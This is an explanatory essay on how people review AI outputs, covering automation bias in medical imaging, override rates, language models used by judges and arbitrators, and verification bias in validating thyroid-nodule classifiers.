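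Very experienced scan readers sometimes aren't swayed by bad AI advice at all. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 of these readings, so this is weak evidence that experts in general aren't swayed.

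None of these three experiments compares easy cases with hard ones. The closest evidence is a pathology study described in the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. In that study, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital that looked only at the overall improvement would miss this. The review also reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable, so a warning label may not be enough.

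AI advice can also make reviewers more confident without making them re-examine the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, their reasons varied and included the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A reviewer who reports being "very sure" after seeing the AI's answer may therefore be expressing trust in the AI rather than confidence gained from checking the case again.

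### What an override rate can't show

A manager who wants to know whether review is working will probably count how often officers overrule the model. This *override rate* depends on both the model and the reviewer:

override rate = (share of answers that are wrong × share of those overridden) + (share that are right × share of those overridden)

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 answers and override 30 of them. In the first, the model is right 97% of the time, and a careful officer catches all 30 mistakes. In the second, the model is right 70% of the time, like the fictional model in the residue, and an inattentive officer catches only 30 of the 300 mistakes.

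| | Accurate model, careful officer | Weaker model, inattentive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the model | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong answers that reach customers | 0 | 270 |

Any missed errors are among the 970 answers that the officer accepted, so reading the 30 overrides, which are all justified in both offices, wouldn't help the manager find them. If she checked a random 100 of the accepted answers, she would find no errors in the first office and about 28 in the second. This check works for claims with a discoverable answer, such as misread letters. In disputes over reasonable care, a second officer would also disagree with many acceptable answers, even if she didn't know the first decision.

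A third office could also have a 3% override rate with a model that is right 97% of the time. If the officer there reviews 1,000 cases, misses all 30 errors and overturns 30 correct answers, 60 customers get a wrong decision, twice as many as if nobody had reviewed the model's answers.

A high override rate is not a good sign of vigilance. In the used-car experiment, people overrode 30.5% of the advice, but most of the advice they overrode was correct (20.8 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for wrong advice). Since a quarter of all the advice was wrong, people overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the correct advice, which means they were only slightly able to tell the two apart.

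People can override a model more often over time even if it never makes a mistake. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with advice that was always sound, and never told them whether they had been right. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice over time. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against their own opinions. A manager who saw overrides increase in this way might wrongly conclude that the model was getting worse.

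Pressure from managers can lower the override rate. In Allegheny County, supervisors who wanted to dismiss a report with a score of 18 or more had to explain why in writing, and an internal team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment so that nobody would accuse them of ignoring the tool. One call screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, but the researchers then saw it change one. These workers were formally allowed to disagree with the score, and some had good reasons to, but doing so was tedious and felt risky. An insurance office that sets a target for overrides may likewise end up measuring how obedient its officers are.

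### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that automation leaves people with the hardest work is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants and aircraft where computers did the routine work and human operators stepped in when something went wrong. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but left them an arbitrary collection of tasks that couldn't be automated. The designers might have given little thought to helping operators do these tasks.

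Taking over is harder for someone who hasn't been doing the job. An operator who controls a process by hand knows its recent history and can adjust it smoothly. After months of watching a computer, she may have lost that skill, and she has to use it when the process is behaving strangely. Knowledge also fades without use, and people develop it only by applying it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned from manual work, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

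Even highly motivated people can't watch for a rare fault for more than about half an hour, and requiring them to keep a log doesn't ensure that they notice what they write. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because its decisions are better than people's, since an operator who disagrees with it has no clear basis for deciding which of them is right.

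Insurance officers have some advantages over power plant operators and pilots. They see open claims every day and can usually take an hour over a difficult one, while a pilot may have seconds. If the model is wrong on 30% of these claims, errors are also common enough that boredom is a weaker explanation for missing them. But it is harder for an officer to decide whom to believe. An operator can eventually see whether the plant has stabilised, while an officer may never learn whether she was right about a claim, so even plenty of practice may teach her little.

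Training new staff could be the bigger difficulty. An officer may learn to judge disputes by first deciding hundreds of claims for cracked windscreens and burst pipes. If an office settles those claims by rule and has a model draft answers to the rest, new officers get little practice at deciding claims themselves. The least experienced readers were the most easily misled in both the mammogram and the aneurysm studies, so an office that stops producing experienced officers would probably also review the model's drafts less well.

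*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of lost skill among practising doctors. It covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill or attention, but the two periods involved different patients, and something else may have changed at the centres. Finding a growth on a screen is also a different skill from settling a dispute, so an insurer can learn very little from the size of the drop.

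People can also get out of the habit of disagreeing with AI. The workers in Allegheny County said they challenged the score less than they once had and discussed its failings less often with colleagues. They attributed this partly to getting used to the tool and partly to managers' dismissive replies to their feedback. They may have remained just as able to spot a bad score but stopped seeing the point of challenging it.

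Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. An insurance office could easily do the same by giving each officer some claims without the model's answer. This would take time, but the manager would also see how the officers decide when the model hasn't influenced them.

### When people and AI do better together

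People and AI working together sometimes do better than either alone, but this is not the norm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. There were gains where people had been better than the AI and losses where the AI had been better. A combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than people alone, which may be the comparison that matters to an office that doesn't intend to let a model decide by itself.

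*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to improve accuracy by combining people's answers with an AI's. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions about factual knowledge, long documents and whether someone was being deceptive. On a test set of 952 questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%. The best method of choosing between them, based on how confident each was, scored 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers than the model alone, and the study was far too small to rule out chance.

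The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have scored 77.8%. Most of that possible gain was missed because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance. This is a serious obstacle for an office that wants to send its officers only the claims where they would improve the result.

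On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, people working alone got 28.4% right. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, they got 38.3%, slightly more than the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but on those it had got wrong it rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

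On the same 122 questions, however, choosing between the person's answer and the model's did better than either alone when Xu and colleagues analysed each participant separately, although the gain wasn't statistically significant for majority votes. In one set of deception questions, people were better at recognising social manipulation and the model was better at recognising technical threats. The participants weren't experts, who might add more. But the model was much weaker than the best available in late 2026, and a stronger one might leave experts less to add.

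The child-welfare workers had a clearer advantage, because they had information that the program lacked. In one case, the score was high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers knew this and overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the workers ordered an investigation because a caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the family. Kawakami and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that workers in the same county could reliably detect and override erroneous scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the workers' decisions also reduced racial disparities in the program's recommendations. This is strong evidence that the workers did more than approve those recommendations, though it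 doesn't prove that each decision was more accurate.

Reviewers also differ in ability. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicts reoffending. Letting every judge override the tool freely would probably make predictions worse on average, but forbidding overrides would prevent the best judges from improving on it. A court needs to observe outcomes to identify those judges, and an insurance office has no such outcomes to observe in disputes over reasonable care.

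An insurance office can help its claims officers get information the model lacks. For example, an officer who phones a customer may learn that a bicycle was in a locked courtyard, which is a better reason to overrule the model than a change of mind after rereading the same file. The office could also have the model advise on fewer claims. Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the AI's sound advice when it advised on only some decisions, and exploratory evidence suggested that their accuracy improved. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less of it. An office might therefore let experienced officers decide some claims alone and give new officers more help, although new officers also most need practice without it.

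## Courts and legal work

### Why close disputes reach a judge

People settle most legal disputes without a trial. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed a theory about the disputes they don't settle. Suppose a builder sues a customer for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If both think the builder has a 90% chance of winning, the builder expects to keep $80,000 after costs, and the customer expects to pay $100,000. Any settlement between those figures suits both of them. They will go to trial only if the builder is so much more optimistic than the customer that the difference outweighs the $20,000 that settling would save:

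(builder's estimate − customer's estimate) × $100,000 > $20,000

Each estimate is the probability that the builder will win, so the two must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

A gap that large is most likely in a close case. Both sides will misjudge the evidence a little. If the builder has a signed contract and photographs of the finished work, a small misjudgment might move an estimate of the builder's chance of winning from 95% to 92%. If the evidence is finely balanced, a misjudgment of the same size might move it from 60% to 35%. Close cases should therefore be more common in trials than in disputes generally, which may be why Lera and colleagues found so few lawsuits that were easy to forecast. The theory assumes that both sides care only about the money in dispute, but an insurer that fears a precedent may take a clear case to trial.

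Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges may select cases for AI in a similar way. They expect a judge to consult a language model when dictionaries and other methods have failed, which will tend to happen in the cases that are hardest to decide. Their point doesn't extend to tedious work, since any overworked judge might want a summary of a long file even when the result is obvious. If they are right, settlement removes many of the clear disputes, and judges answer many of the remaining clear questions without AI.

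Nobody has tested this hypothesis on judges. Evidence for the settlement theory doesn't support it, because that theory depends on two parties disagreeing, while this one depends on one person being unsure. The best evidence for the hypothesis is indirect and comes from the trip planners and child-welfare workers who relied on AI more when they were uncertain. Nielsen and colleagues cite some evidence of a different pattern, from a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided cases first and then asked a language model to justify the result. Judges who work that way could use a model as often in easy cases as in hard ones.

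### A trampoline and a robbery

The hypothesis grew out of two opinions by Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a man had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurance covered "landscaping". Newsom wrote that he had thought about the word for hours. Dictionaries didn't help. Requiring landscaping to involve something natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, while requiring it to improve a garden's appearance would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement.

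Newsom then asked ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes and Bard's was less definite, and he concluded that the work might count as landscaping. The court decided the case on another ground, so the chatbots didn't affect the result. Newsom published his questions and the answers in an appendix, so others could repeat the exercise.

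In March 2025 Nielsen and colleagues put the trampoline question ten times each to GPT-4 and to Gemini 1.5, a successor to Bard. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini leaned towards no all ten times. A judge who had used only one model would have seen ten answers favouring the same side and no sign that the question was open. The rerun can't show how the 2024 models would have answered if Newsom had asked them repeatedly, but it shows that the answer can depend on which company's product a judge uses.

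Newsom took more samples in his second case, *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left, all within about a minute. The question was whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier under the federal sentencing guidelines. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The answers varied in wording but had the same core idea, that restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. He thought such agreement made it more likely that a model's answer was correct. An earlier decision controlled the case, and he was writing to persuade his colleagues to reconsider that decision.

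Nielsen and colleagues also repeated this experiment and found the same core, even after increasing the sample to 100 answers. But they object to treating consistency as a sign of correctness, since a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy will do so every morning. In the trampoline rerun, GPT-4 and Gemini were each consistent but disagreed with each other, so at least one of them was wrong.

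Agreement between different models is slightly better evidence, but models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. The models in *Deleon* also had an easier task than the court. They described what "physically restrained" usually means, while the court had to decide whether the phrase covers pointing a gun. Even a perfect definition leaves that open to argument, because a gun is a device and it presumably kept the cashier where he was.

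Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones. If a model answers both yes and no to a question that has a right answer, one of its answers must be wrong. A judge can therefore repeat a question to find a reason to distrust a model, but not to show that she should trust it.

### Changing the winner

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often models contradict themselves on hard cases. They took 500 federal appeals decisions in which a three-judge panel had split two to one. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers then asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, with settings meant to minimise randomness. They called a model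 unstable on a case if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner. They counted the party that had won in court as the right answer.

| Model | Questions on which the winner changed | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.5 was far more stable than GPT-4o but no more accurate. The models also agreed with each other on 70 to 79% of answers, much more often than any of them agreed with the court. A judge who took either stability or agreement between models as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

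The low accuracy is less damning than it looks, because human judges might not have done much better. Suppose that in each case two thirds of all appeals judges would favour the same side, and that the three judges on the panel vote independently. When the panel splits, the more popular side wins two thirds of the time. A fourth judge would then match the panel's majority in only 56% of cases:

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 56%

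Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were slightly below that, and Gemini 1.5 was about ten points below it. All three worked from five paragraphs instead of the full record. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. We would expect this in cases that divided the judges, but a litigant could reasonably object if the result depended on which run the court used.

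These models date from 2024. OpenAI's o1, a newer type of model that reasons at length before answering, did better than GPT-4o but still changed the winner on 14 of 50 questions (28%). More recent tests suggest that the problem persists on hard questions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had some models write arguments for each side of 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, while others acted as judges. All the judge models were sensitive to the order in which the parties and arguments appeared.

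Suttle and Lillis could establish this without knowing the right answers. They argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion without letting the more skilful advocate decide the case. Nobody can say which side should have won a case that split an appeals court, but the order of two paragraphs clearly shouldn't decide it. This kind of test can expose a defect in how a model handles contested cases, though passing it wouldn't show that the model's decisions were good.

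### Asking the public

When a court wants the ordinary meaning of a word, researchers can check a model's answer by asking ordinary people. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 15 models with those of more than 1,300 people in an earlier survey. The survey covered 138 invented insurance disputes, with about 30 answers to each. In one, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water. An artist's bathtub full of paint cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that it did.

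The researchers asked the models about each dispute in nine ways, for example whether the policy covered the customer, whether it did not cover him, or whether the model disagreed that it did. The models gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plainest version of the question. A lawyer could reword a question until the model gave the answer her client needed, then show the court only that answer.

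Some of the phrasings could confuse a person, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. At best, it matched the public's majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering that the policy covered the loss. The 83% figure is generous because the researchers used the survey answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no. The study is good evidence against how courts and scholars were using chatbots in 2024, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

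A newer study examines what counts as reasonable, the question the fictional insurance office faced. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, or how many weeks late a building project can reasonably be. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. Because these questions have no right answers, the researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's.

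The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied much less, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Suppose people's views of an acceptable delay run from two weeks to eight, and a model always sets the limit at four. A builder who finished five weeks late might persuade a jury but would always lose if the model decided the case. The law would become more predictable, which builders and customers might both welcome, but it would include a four-week limit that no legislature or court had chosen.

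The models' answers also favoured governments and companies more than people's answers did, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. They also gave the models almost no facts and asked only for a number, without reasoning, so a model might be more flexible after reading a whole case file. Still, a court that checked only whether a model's answers were stable and within the normal human range would miss this kind of skew.

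### Models in the judge's seat

In *Judge AI* (2026, first posted in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a full case to decide by repeating an experiment in which 31 federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The original researchers varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. Posner and Saran gave the model the materials 100 times, 25 for each combination.

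GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier decision and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the opposite. When the earlier decision supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and the judges did so about 40% of the time. Law students in another version of the experiment behaved more like GPT-4o. In reruns with other settings and newer models, 12 of 14 results were also closer to the students' decisions than to the judges'.

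The experiment had no right answer, because the earlier decision was persuasive but not binding, and a judge could depart from it without making a legal error. Posner and Saran say no objective standard exists for deciding who did better, yet they take GPT-4o's resemblance to students as a sign that it was the worse judge. This argument is weak, because students can lack experience and still be right to ignore a defendant's charm. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4o followed the formal law more closely than the judges did. Whether that is good depends on how much freedom we want judges to have.

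The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a case that had a right answer and that 61 federal judges had already decided. A woman was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving, and the judge had to choose between the laws of Kansas, which would limit part of her damages to $250,000, and Nebraska, which would allow the full $750,000. Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, where the rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where the standard favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers treated the state where both friends lived as the one with that relationship.

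GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the designated law in every run. The judges chose it 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This is strong evidence that recent models can find the governing law in a long file and apply it, regardless of whether a party is a paramedic or a drug dealer. The judges had only 50 minutes, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

However, in the Wyoming half of the experiment, a program that knew where the accident had happened could have chosen the law without a language model. In South Dakota, the answer was clear because the designers had built the facts to point to one state. Posner and Saran acknowledge that some judges may have been using the discretion that a standard gives them, in which case their "errors" were not errors. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform in disputes where good legal arguments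 support both sides, as they did in the split appeals.

Courts also cannot assume that models will get every question with a clear answer right. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether models apply the right version of a statute that has changed. All nine model configurations in the main test scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old one. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on old-law cases. An accuracy figure based mainly on recent disputes would hide this weakness from a court with a long backlog. But this failure is easier to guard against than a bad judgment about reasonableness, because a simple rule could compare the date of the events with the date the law changed and flag the case for a person.

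### Hidden clauses and blind comparisons

Some of the best evidence in favour of models comes from researchers who created a ground truth. Courts often have to supply a term that a contract lacks, and critics of using AI for this had argued that no experiment could show whether a model was right. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%.

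When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms to change the balance of a deal, the models' predictions changed too, so the models were not just recalling standard contracts. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal. When it was unusual, they were right about 60% of the time, which was still better than any group of people.

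The difference between normal and unusual clauses matters because of the settlement theory. If a missing term has an obvious commercial answer, both sides' lawyers can probably predict what a court will decide, so they have good reason to settle. The gaps that reach a judge may more often come from unusual deals, where 60% is a better guide to a model's accuracy than 88%. The experiment also hid clauses that the parties had agreed on. Parties who left a term out may have avoided the subject because they couldn't agree, in which case there is no agreed term for a model to recover. Arbel and Hoffman accept this limit for deliberate disagreements.

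In the Stanford study *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors wrote short answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask after class. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, including some between the two AI systems. When an AI answer was paired with a professor's, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

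Gemini's advantage extended to questions without clear answers. It won 77% of comparisons about the content of a case or statute and 74% of those about how the law would apply to new facts. It also had the advantage on questions that the professors who wrote them had marked as depending on a vague standard or lacking a clear rule. All 16 professors preferred the AI answers overall, and they agreed about particular pairs more often than a general preference for AI would explain. Longer answers tended to win, but length and style explained only part of the advantage.

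A blind preference test is a good way to compare explanations when several answers could be acceptable. In this one, subject experts who didn't know which answers came from AI usually thought the AI explanation was the better one to give a student. The AI's 75% win rate doesn't show how often its explanations were right, because a professor choosing between two mistaken answers still has to pick one, and she may prefer a careful argument for the side that would lose in court.

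The researchers also asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to do no research, so their considered opinions might have compared better with the model's. This matters little for tutoring, where a quick answer is often the realistic alternative, but more for a judge, who can take days and has to choose a winner. She could reasonably use such a model to lay out the arguments on each side, but the Stanford result gives her little reason to let it decide between them.

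### Which legal questions AI receives

The tests show how models handle contested questions, but not how often judges and lawyers ask them such questions. Newsom's two opinions are poor evidence of that because he was showing colleagues what the technology could do, and Nielsen and colleagues found at least one other case from the same period that he could have used. A judge demonstrating a new method of interpretation has good reason to pick a word that puzzles people. The same judge might also use a chatbot for summaries every day without ever mentioning it.

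Other uses are hard to observe. Some American judges require lawyers to disclose AI use, but Nielsen and colleagues found no disclosures in 20 recent filings before such judges in California. Asking judges whether they use AI wouldn't show how they use it, since one who uses it weekly to summarise transcripts and one who uses it to decide close questions could give the same answer. A useful survey would ask each judge about the last few questions she gave a model, and whether she already had an answer in mind.

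The AI errors that come to light are mostly citations to cases that don't exist. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that courts are receiving more and more filings with such citations and have punished some of the lawyers responsible. These mistakes are among the easiest to catch, because anyone can look up a case. If a model instead gives a lawyer a doubtful reading of "reasonable care", the other side will argue against it like any other weak argument, and nobody will record an AI error. Because of this form of verification bias, court records make AI look worst at a task that a clerk can check in a minute and contain almost nothing about its performance on disputed standards.

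Legal departments are rapidly increasing their use of AI agents, but this growth doesn't show whether models are receiving the hardest legal questions. The agents could be searching thousands of documents for relevant emails, which a lawyer can check by sampling, or drafting contracts whose weaknesses may take years to appear.

Court policies could influence which questions models receive, but many don't address this. Some judges require a person to review everything AI has written. That is a sensible precaution against invented citations, but it applies equally to summaries and to disputed interpretations, which are much harder to check. Nielsen and colleagues would go further and discourage judges from treating a question's difficulty as a reason to use a language model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran similarly imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that need only a mechanical application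 of rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

AI already has a narrow role in arbitration, in which parties have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association, headed by former Michigan chief justice Bridget McCormack, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each decision before it becomes final. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes McCormack's project as a decision-maker that would make mistakes, as judges do, but would have enough time for its cases.

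This is close to the reverse design, because the association chose a narrow and relatively routine type of dispute for the model and kept a person in charge of the result. But a "documents only" dispute can still lack a clear answer. The restriction is a real safeguard because it excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is lying, but it still allows an argument about whether a three-week delay was reasonable, which the parties can make entirely on paper. The association could find out how routine the cases are by checking how often two human arbitrators, working separately, disagree about them.

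Cheap arbitration could also change which disputes people bring. In the builder's case, a trial cost each side $10,000, so the parties would refuse to settle only if their estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. If an AI arbitrator cut the cost to $1,000 each, a difference of just over 2 points would be enough. Disputes with fairly predictable results would then be more likely to go to a decision, so an AI arbitrator this cheap might receive easier cases, on average, than the judges and arbitrators it replaces.

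## Medicine: indeterminate results and outcomes that are never checked

Doctors can sometimes settle a question that a court would have to leave open. A surgeon can remove a suspicious lump and a pathologist can examine it under a microscope for cancer, which is a much better reference standard than a vote. But surgeons mostly remove the lumps that worry somebody, so doctors have a reliable ground truth for some patients and hardly any for the rest. This distorts the accuracy figures of any test that helps decide who has surgery.

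### Thyroid nodules that a needle can't settle

Steward, Carty and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of a Multigene Genomic Classifier in Thyroid Nodules With Indeterminate Cytology*, estimate that ultrasound could find a nodule, or lump, in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, in as many as two thirds of adults. Most nodules are harmless. If one looks suspicious on ultrasound, a doctor draws out some cells through a fine needle, and a pathologist assigns the sample to one of the six categories of the Bethesda system, described in *Prevalence and predictors of malignancy in Bethesda III and IV thyroid nodules*. Category I samples give no diagnosis, category II is benign, category V is suspicious enough that surgery is the usual treatment, and category VI is malignant. In categories III and IV, the cells look abnormal, but the pathologist can't tell from them whether the nodule is cancer.

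About 20% of needle biopsies of thyroid nodules give indeterminate results, although the share ranges from 10% to 38%. Surgery is one way to find out whether these nodules are benign. *Unnecessary thyroid surgery rate for suspicious nodule* covers a centre that worked without molecular tests. Its surgeons removed 36% of the category III nodules and 74% of the category IV nodules. Of the nodules they removed, 81% in category III and 76% in category IV were benign. Such operations can injure the nerve that controls the voice, and some patients need hormone tablets for life.

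Laboratories offer molecular classifiers, which look for signs of cancer in the genetic material of the sampled cells. A patient with a negative result can usually have regular ultrasound checks instead of surgery. One classifier, Afirma GSC, applies a statistical model to the activity of more than 10,000 genes. Another, ThyroSeq v3, examines 112 genes and gives each alteration it finds a score of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how strongly the alteration is linked to cancer. A total of 2 or more is a positive result. That last step is a written rule anyone could apply, so some of these nodules became codifiable cases once laboratories could make the right measurements.

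### Validation on the indeterminate nodules

Both classifiers were tested on the kind of cases they would decide in use, which is the validation the fictional insurance office needs. *Molecular diagnostics in the evaluation of thyroid nodules* summarises the Afirma study, in which every patient had surgery and nobody knew the genomic results beforehand. Experts who hadn't seen those results then diagnosed the removed nodules. Afirma had flagged 91% of the cancers and cleared 68% of the benign nodules.

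Steward and colleagues ran ThyroSeq on stored samples from patients who had surgery, and their pathologists didn't know the test results either. Of 247 nodules in categories III and IV, 150 tested negative, and only four of these were cancers. The other 97 tested positive, and 64 of these were cancers or a borderline type of tumour. In both studies the classifier didn't influence who had surgery, which removes the main source of verification bias.

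The ThyroSeq study still left out patients whose doctors had decided against surgery for other reasons. The share of nodules that turned out to need surgery ranged from 9% to 60% across its sites, so a hospital can't assume that 97% of its own negative results will be right, as in the study. Steward and colleagues calculated that the figure would stay at 95% or more unless over 40% of category III nodules or 60% of category IV nodules needed surgery. Their calculation assumes that the test's sensitivity and specificity don't change with the mix of patients, but spectrum bias makes that doubtful.

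Even after a nodule is removed, pathologists can disagree about the diagnosis, both with each other and with their own earlier readings. They also used to classify NIFTP, a borderline tumour, as a cancer, but no longer do. Steward and colleagues reasonably counted 11 NIFTPs with the cancers, because these tumours need surgery too. On that definition, 68% of ThyroSeq's positive results in the full study were right. If NIFTPs counted as benign, the figure for the same results would be 57%.

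Developers have also built AI tools that grade nodules from ultrasound images, but the evidence for using them on indeterminate nodules is weaker. *Thyroid Nodule Detection and Classification on Small Datasets* left such nodules out of its training and validation data "to ensure diagnostic certainty". This gives clean labels, but it excludes the patients whose doctors most need help. *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence model for thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy* reports on a system at a Chilean hospital where many nodules were never removed. The study used the biopsy category as the reference standard and counted category III or higher as positive. As the paper acknowledges, this measures how well the system finds nodules that need further investigation, not how well it finds cancer.

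Yildirim, Tekcan Sanli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted ACR TI-RADS and Bethesda-like Risk Prediction*, tested an ultrasound tool on indeterminate thyroid nodules. It flagged 78% of the cancers and cleared 66% of the benign nodules. The more accurate of two radiologists, who had helped to develop the tool, flagged 91% and cleared 38%. With only 52 nodules, the study couldn't show that either was better overall. It also left out 35 other indeterminate nodules that the hospital's surgeons never removed. Of the 52 nodules analyzed, 44% were malignant, but the share across all 87 would be 26% if the other 35 were all benign.

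### What surgery leaves out

To recognise some thyroid cancers, a pathologist has to see whether the tumour has broken through its capsule or into blood vessels. A needle biopsy collects only loose cells, which can't show this, so patients who avoid surgery rarely get a definitive diagnosis. Their doctors monitor the nodule by ultrasound, but many thyroid cancers grow so slowly that a malignant nodule can stay the same size for years. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed nodules with benign molecular results for a median of 34 months and found one cancer, a rate of 0.6%. This is reassuring, but it includes only cancers that gave a doctor some reason to re-examine the nodule.

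Missing diagnoses are normal. *A Thyroid Genetic Classifier Correctly Predicts Benign Nodules with Indeterminate Cytology* reports two trials of a different classifier. The trials collected 897 indeterminate samples, but only 270 had both a surgical diagnosis and a valid test score. *A real-world experience of active surveillance in Bethesda IV thyroid nodules* followed 184 patients whose nodules looked low-risk on ultrasound. Surgeons operated on 26 of them and found cancer in 46%. The study gives the rate for the whole group as 7%, which effectively counts every unremoved nodule as benign. The true rate is unknown but probably between these two figures.

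An invented example shows what this does to accuracy figures. Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 indeterminate nodules.

| Test result | Nodules | Removed | Malignant among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 400 | 360 | 270 (75%) |
| Negative | 600 | 60 | 6 (10%) |

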